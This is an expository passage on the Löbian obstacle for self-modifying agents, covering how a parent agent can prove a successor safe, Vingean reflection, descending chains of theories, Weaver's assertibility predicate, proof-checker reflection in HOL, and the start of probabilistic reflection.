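Suppose an agent has two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0. The agent gets 20 dollars if the numbers end up with sum 8 and product 12, gets nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses 1000 dollars for any other result.

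Suppose M builds a successor to look for the numbers. The successor goes through the proofs of PA one by one until it finds a proof of

a + b = 8 ∧ a × b = 12

for some particular a and b. It then writes a and b into the registers and stops. M may approve this successor if it can prove that the successor won't lose money.

First, let M reason in ZF:

1. From the successor's program, M proves that if the successor writes a and b, then PA proves that their sum is 8 and their product is 12.
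2. ZF proves that N is a model of PA, so M can conclude that all of PA's theorems are true in N.
3. So if the successor writes a and b, their sum is 8 and their product is 12.
4. The successor therefore either earns 20 dollars or leaves the registers alone, and M approves it.

M has not worked out which numbers the successor will write. It doesn't need to know that they are 2 and 6.

Now suppose M reasons in PA, like its successor. M can still prove line 1, because that only requires analyzing a program, but it can't prove line 2. Consider the numbers 3 and 5, whose sum is 8 but whose product is 15 instead of the required 12. PA proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so if it also proved that 3 × 5 is 12, it would be inconsistent. To rule this out using line 2, M would have to prove Con(PA). So M can't use the argument to rule out the successor writing 3 and 5 and losing 1000 dollars.

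The difficulty comes from the successor's reliance on proofs, not from the arithmetic. If the successor instead added and multiplied each pair of numbers before writing them, M could approve it in PA, since PA can prove that a program for addition and multiplication gives correct answers. But an agent facing a harder problem may have no such direct test, which is why the designers wanted it to use proofs.

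M can also approve the original successor by running its program step by step inside a proof. The search eventually ends with 2 and 6, in one order or the other, and M can confirm that these numbers earn the 20 dollars. Löb's theorem blocks the general inference from "provable" to "true", but it doesn't prevent M from calculating what one particular program does.

But this route also fails if the required product is 13 instead of 12. No two natural numbers have the sum 8 and the product 13, so the successor will search forever and never touch the registers. It is harmless, but M can't prove this in PA. If the successor ever wrote a pair, PA would have proved something that it also refutes, so PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, the successor would find a proof for some pair and write that pair. PA can prove both of these facts, so in PA the sentence "the successor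 never writes anything" is equivalent to Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove this sentence. A parent that reasons in ZF can prove it easily.

### Approval without prediction

Even when M can run the successor's program in advance, doing so defeats the purpose of having a successor, because M has to find every proof that the successor would find. M can't do this if the successor is faster or cleverer than M, or if the successor's decisions depend on observations that nobody has made yet.

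Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, that an agent shouldn't need to know exactly what its successors will do to approve them. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself. The entry *Vingean reflection* in the online reference work Arbital uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue's programmers did not foresee its individual moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe that it would choose moves that tended to win.

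In the formal argument, the principle becomes a rule that M may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is good". M may not rely on a sentence such as "the successor will write 2 and 6". It may still learn about the successor's program, and must do so to prove line 3. It may establish that the motors move only when a valid proof has come in, but it may not work out which proof that will be.

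The workshop summary *Vingean Reflection* contrasts this with backward induction, the standard method for solving games with several moves. Backward induction first settles what to do in every situation that could arise at the last move, then uses those answers to settle the move before, and so on back to the beginning. An agent with unlimited computing power could decide this way, but a limited agent has to choose before it has planned all its later actions, so it has to trust its later decisions without knowing what they are.

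This explains why line 4 is so hard to avoid. If M is not allowed to look at particular actions, almost all it knows about them is that the successor will have proved them good. M must somehow infer from this that they are good, and the obvious way is to trust the successor's theory.

### When the environment is uncertain

In the register example, M knows exactly how its environment works. Fallenstein and Soares show that the argument doesn't depend on this. Their version uses the agent with an untrusted component that suggests actions, a checker for its proofs, and a safe default. This agent assigns probabilities to what it might observe next and compares actions by their expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

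Suppose this agent is considering a rewrite that would give it a new suggesting component and a new default. It may go ahead only if it proves that the rewrite is at least as good as its present default. Fallenstein and Soares break this down into three claims:

- The value of the rewrite is the average of what the new version will achieve after each possible observation, with an allowance for the chance that something in the environment interferes with the agent's workings.
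- If the new version always took its own default, the result would be at least as good as the old default.
- Whatever the new version observes, the action it takes will be at least as good as its own default.

The first two claims are about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove them. The third is the reason people give for recommending this design. If the suggested action comes with a valid proof, it is at least as good as the default, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default. To infer from a valid proof that the action is at least as good, the agent needs uniform reflection for the new version's theory. If that theory is the agent's own, Löb's theorem implies that the agent could prove the required instance only if it could already prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The new default would then be the worst possible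 policy, which the designers don't want.

In this model, leaving the code unchanged counts as a choice, and the agent can't use the argument to justify this choice any more than to justify a rewrite. *Vingean Reflection* calls an extreme form of this the AI suicide problem. An agent that is strictly required to prove its future safety, but can't, would prefer to destroy itself.

Fallenstein and Soares also apply the result to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than no rewrite. They treat it as a version of their agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. Such a machine can't prove that a new version with the same theory is consistent, so it meets the Löbian obstacle directly. The default also causes a problem, because if the machine's theory were inconsistent, the default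 machine could approve any action and might happen to approve the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any proposed rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

### Every chain of approvals ends

The ZF parent could approve its PA successor because ZF proves that PA is sound. The PA successor then faces the same problem with its own successor. It can't approve another agent that uses all of PA, but it can approve one that uses a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, because PA proves that each such set is sound.

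Each approved successor can also prove less than its parent. A parent that reasons in ZF can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so it could use the shutdown routine that works through such a sequence. Its successor, which reasons in PA, can't prove this, so it could not use the routine even if it ran on much better hardware.

Two consistent theories T and T′ that both contain PA cannot trust each other, so having them take turns does not avoid the loss. If T′ proves the soundness schema for T, then T′ proves Con(T). That proof can be checked in T, so T proves that Con(T) is provable in T′. If T also proves the soundness schema for T′, then T proves Con(T) and is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The same argument rules out longer circles of trust, in which each theory trusts the next and the last trusts the first.

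The designers could instead start M high in the hierarchy built by repeatedly adding soundness axioms. For line 4, they would add uniform reflection at each level. An agent at level α can then approve successors at any lower level. It can't approve one at level α or higher, because the theory at a higher level contains all the axioms of level α, and an agent that trusted that theory would also have to trust its own. The levels in a chain of successors therefore form a descending sequence of ordinals, and every such sequence is finite.

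Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent at level 7, with ZFC at level 0. It can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches ZFC and can't justify another rewrite in the same way. An agent that starts at level ω has to choose a finite level for its first successor, perhaps a billion, which leaves at most a billion further rewrites. At one per second, they would run out in less than 32 years. Starting at ω·2 would let some later successor make a similar choice, but the chain would still end.

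If the only worry is that the agent will run out of levels, we can start at level 10¹⁰⁰. A short program can list the axioms, and no machine will ever make that many rewrites. Every agent in the chain would reason in T or something stronger, so none would lose the abilities that T provides. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for an agent that could see what was good about its own design, and the agents in this chain can't. The designers trust all 10¹⁰⁰ levels because T is sound and adding the soundness of a sound theory never introduces a falsehood. No agent in the chain can apply that reasoning to its own level, so each can approve a slightly weaker version of itself but not its current version.

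### Displays, notebooks and copies

The same gap between "provable" and "true" appears in situations without a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several of them, and Weaver made them more precise. The button and the assistant are one example of what Weaver calls naturalistic trust, an agent's trust in a reasoner it finds in its environment. Benja Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives another, in which an AI that reasons in PA comes across a theorem prover that also uses PA and is displaying a useful lemma.

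*Vingean Reflection* describes two further cases. One is the notebook problem, in which an AI that has almost run out of memory writes a theorem that was hard to prove into an external notebook. When it needs the theorem a week later, it finds the entry and concludes that it must have proved the sentence. By Löb's theorem, it can't in general go on to conclude that the sentence is true, so it can't rely on its past work without repeating it.

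In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees an exact copy of itself take some action in the same situation. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could apparently save time by taking the same action. A commenter objected that an agent shouldn't always reason like this. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action. Whatever the action was, the agent would infer that it must be provably safe and take it for that reason, without anyone having checked. The summary now requires that the copy made its decision independently, or at least that a chain of imitators leads back to one that did.

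The looser rule from the button case, which lets an agent act on a proof that a proof exists, handles the notebook case but not the copy case, because the copy may also have acted under the looser rule. The copy may have proved that the action is safe, or only that its safety is provable, or only that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. The agent knows that one of these holds but can't tell which, so it has no proof of any particular one. For a similar reason, the looser rule doesn't let M approve a successor that follows the same rule.

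Weaver distinguishes naturalistic trust from reflective trust, which an agent needs when it predicts its own proofs. M lacked reflective trust when it had a short argument that a proof of SAFE exists but no time to write out the proof. In both cases, M could in principle solve the problem with enough computation, by fetching or producing the proof. Two further failures remain no matter how much computation M has.

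### When every case is provable

Suppose M may act only if it proves ∀n A(n), and it can prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and every other case. Weaver points out that M's inability to prove the general claim may not be a flaw. For example, let A(n) be the claim that the first n digits of π do not contain a hundred 9s in a row. We can verify each true case by calculating digits, but there may be no single reason that covers them all, and M would be right not to infer the general claim from the cases it has checked.

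It is more troubling if M has proved in T that every case is provable:

∀n Provable(⌜A(ṅ)⌝).

The engineer would infer ∀n A(n) at once, because she believes that T's theorems are true. Weaver calls a theory reflectively coherent if it proves ∀n A(n) whenever it proves that every A(n) is provable. Goodstein's theorem shows that PA lacks this property, and every other consistent theory T that contains PA lacks it too. In Weaver's proof, which is based on an argument in a 1962 paper by Feferman, A(n) states that n does not encode a proof in T of 0 = 1. T proves that every A(n) is provable, because if A(n) is true, T can prove it by calculation, and if it is false, T proves 0 = 1, from which A(n) follows. A reflectively coherent T would therefore prove ∀n A(n), which is Con(T), and would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

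Someone who knows that T is consistent can rule out that some A(n) is provable but false. T cannot prove that no such A(n) exists, so it is compatible with T that every A(n) is provable and one of them is false.

The looser rule doesn't help here either. It lets M act on a proof that ∀n A(n) is provable, but M has proved only that each A(n) is provable. In Weaver's example, T does not prove ∀n A(n).

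### True or provably true

The remaining failure, which Weaver calls a failure of disjunctive trust, concerns sentences of the form "A, or A is provable". The registers with the impossible product provide an example. Let H be the sentence that the successor never writes anything, and let M reason in PA. PA proves

H ∨ □H.

PA proves that H is equivalent to Con(PA), so if H is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including H. M can therefore prove that either the successor is harmless or PA proves that it is harmless. Either would satisfy the engineer. But if PA is sound, it does not prove H. □H is then false, so PA does not prove □H either. Adding □□H, □□□H and so on to the permitted grounds does not help, since these are all false too.

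We might try to drop the distinction and let M act on any sentence that turns into the required one when we delete all the boxes. H ∨ □H would become H ∨ H, which is as good as H. Weaver shows that this rule is unsafe. By the formal version of Gödel's second theorem, PA proves

□Con(PA) → □(0 = 1),

which is true. When we delete the boxes, we get Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which amounts to the false statement that PA is inconsistent. An agent with this rule could therefore act on falsehoods even though its axioms were true.

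Adding a truth predicate for T's original language doesn't solve the problem either, because M then reasons in the enlarged theory. M might prove that A has a proof in that theory without knowing whether the proof uses the truth predicate. If the proof does use it, M still can't conclude A. Weaver adds that a partial truth predicate like Kripke's wouldn't help either, because Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory whatever predicate the designers add.

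## Formal systems that recover part of the lost trust

The looser rule for the button allows M one extra box, but M may not know how many it needs. So suppose M may take an action b if its goodness is provable at some finite depth, meaning that at least one of Good(b), □Good(b), □□Good(b), and so on holds. A program can add boxes to a sentence, so T can express this condition as a single formula, AnyDepth(b).

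Now let M consider a successor with the same rule. The successor takes b only after proving AnyDepth(b) in T, so M knows □AnyDepth(b) and needs AnyDepth(b). AnyDepth(b) begins with "for some k", and the new box goes in front of those words, so it can't simply be counted as one more of the k boxes. M knows that T proves some k exists, but it doesn't know of any particular k for which T proves the sentence with k boxes, and it can't rule out that only a nonstandard number would do. By Löb's theorem, M can prove □AnyDepth(b) → AnyDepth(b) only if it can already prove AnyDepth(b).

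A self-referential rule fails in the opposite way. The diagonal lemma gives a formula W(b) for which T proves

W(b) ↔ (Good(b) ∨ □W(b)).

T then proves □W(b) → W(b), which is the step M needed. But by Löb's theorem, T also proves W(b) for every action b, so an agent that may act whenever it proves W(b) may take any action.

### An endless list of theories

M could also avoid trusting its own theory by trusting a different one. Suppose there is a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each Tₙ consists of PA and uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. M reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and the next successor in T₂. No theory needs reflection for itself, and the sequence never ends, unlike a descending sequence of ordinals. The definition is circular, because the axioms of each theory mention the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof, mostly by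 Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition.

These theories are inconsistent. All the theories on the list have the same form, so adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof of 0 = 1 should give a T₁ proof of 0 = 1. If T₀ can prove this, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, so is T₁. But T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T₀ is inconsistent.

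The shift takes some care, because formulas in the proof may mention the theories in disguised ways. Löb's theorem gives the same result without it. Let I be the sentence "every theory on the list is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By its reflection axioms, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.

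PA therefore proves that if PA proves I, then I holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I. Since T₀ contains PA, it proves that T₁ is inconsistent, but its axioms also prove that T₁ is consistent.

### Trust with a condition

Marcello Herreshoff repaired the list by attaching a condition to each theory's trust. Let ψ(n) be the formula stating that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. Each Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

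ψ(n) → ∀x (Provableₙ₊₁(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)),

where Provableₙ₊₁ expresses provability in Tₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all true, and PA proves each of them by checking a single number. So every Tₙ proves ψ(n) and can trust Tₙ₊₁ without restriction. A chain of agents can go on forever, and no agent in it reasons in anything weaker than PA.

The proof of inconsistency now fails at line 3. That line requires PA to prove that every Tₙ proves its own condition ψ(n), which PA could do only if it could prove that ZF is consistent. To block the proof, ψ(n) must refer to a theory stronger than PA. If ψ(n) were about contradictions in PA, PA could prove that every Tₙ proves ψ(n), and line 3 would hold. Either ψ(n) could be verified by calculation, or PA would be inconsistent and prove everything.

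To show that Herreshoff's theories are consistent, let PA⁺ be PA with a truth symbol, Tarski's clauses, and induction for formulas that contain the symbol. We can argue in PA⁺:

1. Suppose T₀ has a proof of 0 = 1. The proof has a first false line. The axioms of PA are true and the rules preserve truth, so this line must be one of T₀'s trust axioms.
2. That axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves some false sentence.
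3. The proof of this false sentence also has a first false line, so ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a false sentence. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n.
4. So ZF is consistent.

PA⁺ therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, PA⁺ could verify the contradiction and conclude that ZF is consistent. But ZF can define truth in N and carry out PA⁺'s reasoning, so ZF would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is consistent too. The consistency of the other theories follows one at a time, because if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that T₁ is consistent.

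The drawback is that every theory on the list proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let J be the sentence "every theory on the list proves ¬Con(ZF)", and suppose that PA proves J. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ¬Con(ZF), so by its trust axiom Tₙ proves that if ψ(n) is true, ZF is inconsistent. Tₙ also proves that if ψ(n) is false, ZF is inconsistent, because n then encodes a contradiction in ZF. So each Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZF), which gives J. PA can formalize this argument, so PA proves J by Löb's theorem. The same argument then shows that every Tₙ, including T₀, proves ¬Con(ZF).

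The theories are therefore consistent but not sound, much like PA + ¬Con(PA). Suppose M must ensure that a valve eventually closes. Reasoning in T₀, it could approve a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and closes the valve if it finds one, but if ZF is consistent, the valve will never close.

### Which theory proves the cases?

The demand on general claims is that an agent should be able to conclude ∀n A(n) once it has proved that A(n) is provable for every n. Weaver proved that no consistent theory containing PA can meet this demand. The descending theories are consistent and contain PA, so they can't meet it either, although Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they do.

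The two claims differ in what "provable" refers to. T₀'s trust axioms let it conclude ∀n A(n) once it has proved that T₁ proves every A(n). T₀ can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because it proves that PA proves each case and that T₁ contains PA. Every other theory on the list proves the theorem in the same way, so M and all its successors could use the shutdown routine that works through such a sequence.

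Weaver's demand has the same theory in both places. His proof depends on this, because it uses the fact that T₀ would prove everything if it were inconsistent. An inconsistent T₀ wouldn't make T₁ prove everything, so his proof doesn't apply when the cases are provable in T₁.

Weaver's result therefore stands, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's claim is correct only if the cases are provable in the next theory on the list. With that restriction, the claim is still useful to an agent judging a successor, but it doesn't help M with a notebook of theorems that M itself proved in T₀.

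*Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) develops Artemov's idea of a selector proof, which starts from the same kind of premise. A selector proof gives M a program that produces a proof of A(n) for whichever n M needs. It doesn't give M the sentence ∀n A(n), so it doesn't help if M's designers require that sentence before M acts.

### Less trust, but no false theorems

We can avoid the false theorems by asking each theory to trust the next one less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a list that he constructed with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It uses the same condition, with ZFC in place of ZF, but each Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA:

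ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof that T₀ is consistent begins by supposing, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition fails at n, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. The rest of the argument is the same as for Herreshoff's theories.

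These theories are also sound, because each adds a single axiom to PA, and that axiom is true because the next theory really is consistent. An agent in T₀ can approve a successor in T₁ if the agent's standard is a Π₁ sentence, since proving T₁ consistent is enough to trust its Π₁ theorems. "The valve never opens" is such a standard. Fallenstein gives the example "do not destroy the world", assuming a program could work out whether the world has been destroyed before any given time. The standard "the valve closes at some point" isn't Π₁, so these theories don't let M delegate that task.

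Each theory on this list is weaker than the one before it, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But logicians can measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

The button example shows why the theories on an endless list can't all be sound if each fully trusts the next. Suppose each agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses the button, and can either press it or build the next agent. The agent in T₀ knows that its successor will act only after proving in T₁ that the button will be pressed. Because it fully trusts T₁, it concludes that the button will be pressed, so it builds the successor instead of pressing the button itself. If every agent does the same, nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody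 will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and show that it also arises in a single theory whose axiom of self-trust is too strong.

A general theorem also sets a limit that no choice of ψ can avoid. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false Σ₂ sentence. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory that proves uniform reflection for the next one also proves that the next one is 2-consistent. So if a program can produce an endless list with full trust, the theories on it can't all be sound. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov had independently asked whether the theorem also holds for some lists that no program can produce. Łełyk and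 Walsh find that the answer depends in part on how complex a definition we allow. This doesn't affect M, which couldn't use such a list.

### Safe for κ steps

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contains another construction, due to Fallenstein, in which all the agents reason in the same theory. It adds to PA a new name κ ("kappa") for a number, about which the axioms reveal very little. Call the theory Tκ. For each sentence φ it has the axiom

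κ > 0 → (Provableκ(⌜φ⌝) → φ⁻),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. There is a similar axiom for formulas with free variables. If φ doesn't mention κ, then φ⁻ is just φ, and the axiom is Tκ's own soundness schema with the condition κ > 0 in front. Tκ can't prove this condition, because it would then prove its own consistency.

We can show by induction that the axioms of Tκ are true in N whatever natural number κ stands for:

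- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are true.
- Suppose the axioms are all true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true in every model of Tκ, including N with κ standing for n. But φ⁻ replaces κ by κ − 1, which is now n, so φ⁻ is true. The new axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1.

Tκ is therefore consistent, and those of its theorems that don't mention κ are true.

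To use this theory, the designers change the standard. Before taking an action, M now has to prove only that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, rather than forever. Suppose M wants to build a successor with the same standard. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, M knows that whatever the successor does, the successor has proved that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. By the axiom, M can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Building the successor takes one step, which M can check directly, so M has proved that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, as its standard requires. The successor can use the same argument about the next agent.

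If M proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, the engineer can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, because the result is true whether κ is a thousand, a billion or any other number. M can't draw this conclusion, because a proof about a named object generalizes to all objects only if no premise mentions that name, and the axioms of Tκ mention κ.

An agent that reasons in Tκ also avoids the procrastination paradox. The sentence "somebody presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, unless somebody has already pressed it. Since the theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, M can't prove this sentence while leaving the button to someone else. For the same reason, M can't delegate such a task even to a successor that would carry it out. The method suits standards that can fail only at some definite step, such as keeping a valve shut.

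It's also unclear what κ should mean to M, which never learns anything more about it. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* presents a variant in which the agent can prove that κ is greater than any particular number. Being able to prove this would make the theory inconsistent under the axiom above, so the variant also changes the axiom.

### Assertible in place of true

Weaver doesn't try to prove the soundness schema. He changes what M may act on, using a new predicate Assert. Assert(A) means that A has a perfect rational justification, in the ordinary sense of a convincing argument and not of a formal proof in some system. He starts from a theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and adds these principles, along with induction for formulas that contain Assert:

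- "A and B" is assertible if and only if A and B are both assertible. "A or B" is assertible if and only if at least one of them is.
- ∀n A(n) is assertible if and only if A(n) is assertible for every number n. If A(n) is assertible for some n, then so is ∃n A(n).
- If A → B and A are assertible, then so is B.
- A → Assert(A), for every formula A. Weaver calls this capture.
- All the axioms are assertible.

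Weaver's list doesn't include release, the principle Assert(A) → A. He thinks release would be circular, because it would endorse every justification, including those that rely on release. He also leaves out the law of excluded middle (A or not A) for formulas that contain Assert.

The liar sentence shows why the system cannot include release. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬Assert(L). If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. This contradiction lets the system prove ¬L. With release, ¬L would give ¬Assert(L), which is equivalent to L, and the system would be inconsistent. Without release, the argument stops at ¬L. Adding the law that either A or not A would also cause a problem, since the system could then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

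In this system, M can carry out the engineer's argument about the very theory it is using, with "assertible" in place of "true". All the axioms are assertible and modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, so by induction every line of a proof is assertible. The system therefore proves

∀x (Provable(x) → Assert(x)),

where Provable refers to the system itself. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the principles provide only half of each T-sentence, from A to Assert(A). The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it doesn't prove that it is consistent.

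Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, so does Assert(A). The rule deals with every case in which M already has the proof it needs except for a last step from "provable" to "true":

- When the assistant reports a proof of SAFE, M infers Assert(SAFE) and may press the button.
- If M has proved that every A(n) is provable, it infers that every A(n) is assertible, and therefore that ∀n A(n) is assertible.
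- From "H, or H is provable", M infers "H is assertible, or H is assertible", and so Assert(H).

The rule avoids a flaw in the proposal to delete all the boxes, which turned a true sentence of PA, of the form □A → □B, into the false claim that PA is inconsistent. M can infer that a sentence is assertible from the fact that it is provable, but not the reverse, so it can't turn □A → □B into Assert(A → B).

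Weaver proves that the rule is safe if T is sound. In that case, for any false sentence A of arithmetic, the system does not prove A, Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)), or any longer version. The proof puts false sentences of arithmetic in a first stage and puts Assert(A) in the stage after A. Weaver then checks that no axiom is in any stage and that modus ponens never derives a sentence in a stage from sentences outside all of them. It is not enough for T to be consistent. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is, so M may take any action.

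The drawback is that M presses the button without ever concluding that pressing is safe. The engineer can justify the rule with Weaver's theorem, but that theorem assumes that T is sound, which M can't prove. The principles also put few limits on what "assertible" means. They would all hold if every sentence were assertible, so if T is consistent, M can never prove that any sentence is *not* assertible.

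Successors are harder to handle because each adds a layer of assertibility. Suppose a successor acts only after proving that success is assertible. M can then conclude only that it is assertible that success is assertible, which is weaker than its own standard. To account for the extra layer, Weaver adds an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater by 1 than the next and distinct from Fallenstein's κ. The first agent has to prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over, and the second κ₂ times. When the second agent meets its standard, the extra layer brings the first agent's total to exactly κ₁.

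All these agents reason in the same system, but the constants can't all stand for ordinary numbers, because they decrease forever. By compactness, the axioms about them are still consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He assumes, without proof, that his theorems about Assert also hold in this larger system, and he thinks it unlikely that the problem as posed can be solved without nonstandard numbers. He also suggests a simpler approach, in which the second agent proves theorems but the first takes all the actions, so the second becomes an assistant again.

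### Trust in a working proof checker

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tested some of these ideas using HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), whose variables can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. They start from a description of HOL written inside HOL, and call the described logic "inner HOL" and the logic that describes it "outer HOL". Their software then proves, for a given sentence φ, that if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ.

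By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL can't prove this for every sentence unless it assumes something that inner HOL doesn't. The extra assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that it can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining fewer, smaller sets. With this assumption, outer HOL can build a model of inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that whatever is provable in inner HOL is true in all its models, so a provable φ is true in this one.

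That leaves the step from "⌜φ⌝ is true in the model" to φ, which is half of a T-sentence. Tarski's theorem rules out a single general proof of this step for all sentences of outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that proves, for a given sentence, that its meaning in the model matches its meaning outside. It doesn't work for sentences that mention the large type from which they built the model. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from polymorphism, which lets a single HOL definition apply to many types of object.

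Fallenstein and Kumar apply the method to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It accepts an update only with a proof that the update is safe, and the update may include a new replacement mechanism. Their first version of reflection can't be repeated, because a proof in inner HOL can't assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. To fix this, they count the cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system accepts an update v only with a proof of

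∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

If this sentence is provable in inner HOL, then outer HOL proves

∀t (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

So trusting the proof uses up one cardinal. But installing v is an update, so if v is safe for t updates, the current version is safe for t + 1, provided that its own code is safe up to the first update. The current version therefore needs t + 1 cardinals to be safe for t + 1 updates. This is the same requirement it imposes on v, with t + 1 in place of t, so the next version can reuse the argument.

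This technique, model polymorphism, resembles Fallenstein's κ construction, since in both the number of remaining steps falls by one with each act of trust. But here t is an ordinary variable, and the engineer can state exactly what she has to assume. If LCA(t) holds for every t, the first version is safe for any number of updates. ZFC doesn't prove that inaccessible cardinals exist, but set theorists often work with the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. Under that assumption, it is easy to construct a model of HOL in which LCA(t) holds for every t.

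Other proof software deals with reflection in ways that resemble the repairs on paper. Nuprl has a rule for inferring φ from "φ is provable", but each use of the rule has a level, and the proof of φ may use the rule only at lower levels. Milawa lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove that every sentence the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. This condition compares two kinds of provability, so nobody has to prove that the old checker is sound, but the new checker can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would require a proof that the new checker's theorems are true, which would let the new checker prove more than the old one. According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Kumar's next goal was to build toy agents in HOL that reason by model polymorphism.

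## Trust expressed as probability

So far, M could use a sentence only if there was some kind of proof of it, but most reasoning allows degrees of belief. A mathematician can be fairly confident without a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture), and a proof of a related result can make her more confident. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that holds for exactly the true sentences, and Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove. Neither applies directly to an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

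Paul Christiano brought this idea to a MIRI workshop and developed it with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### A margin around each probability

We add a symbol P to the language of T. P(φ) is the probability the agent actually gives to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝), with corner quotes, is the agent's own expression for that number, which can occur inside sentences. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that every theorem of T gets probability 1, every contradiction gets 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The agent in effect spreads weight over the models of T, and a sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

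We might want the agent to know its probabilities exactly, so that if P(φ) is 0.7, it is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.7. That leads to a contradiction. Christiano and his co-authors asked for slightly less. For every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If the agent gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It knows the number to any precision we choose, but not exactly.

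The probabilistic relative of the liar is "my probability for this sentence is below one half". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D for which T proves

D ↔ P(⌜D⌝) < 1/2.

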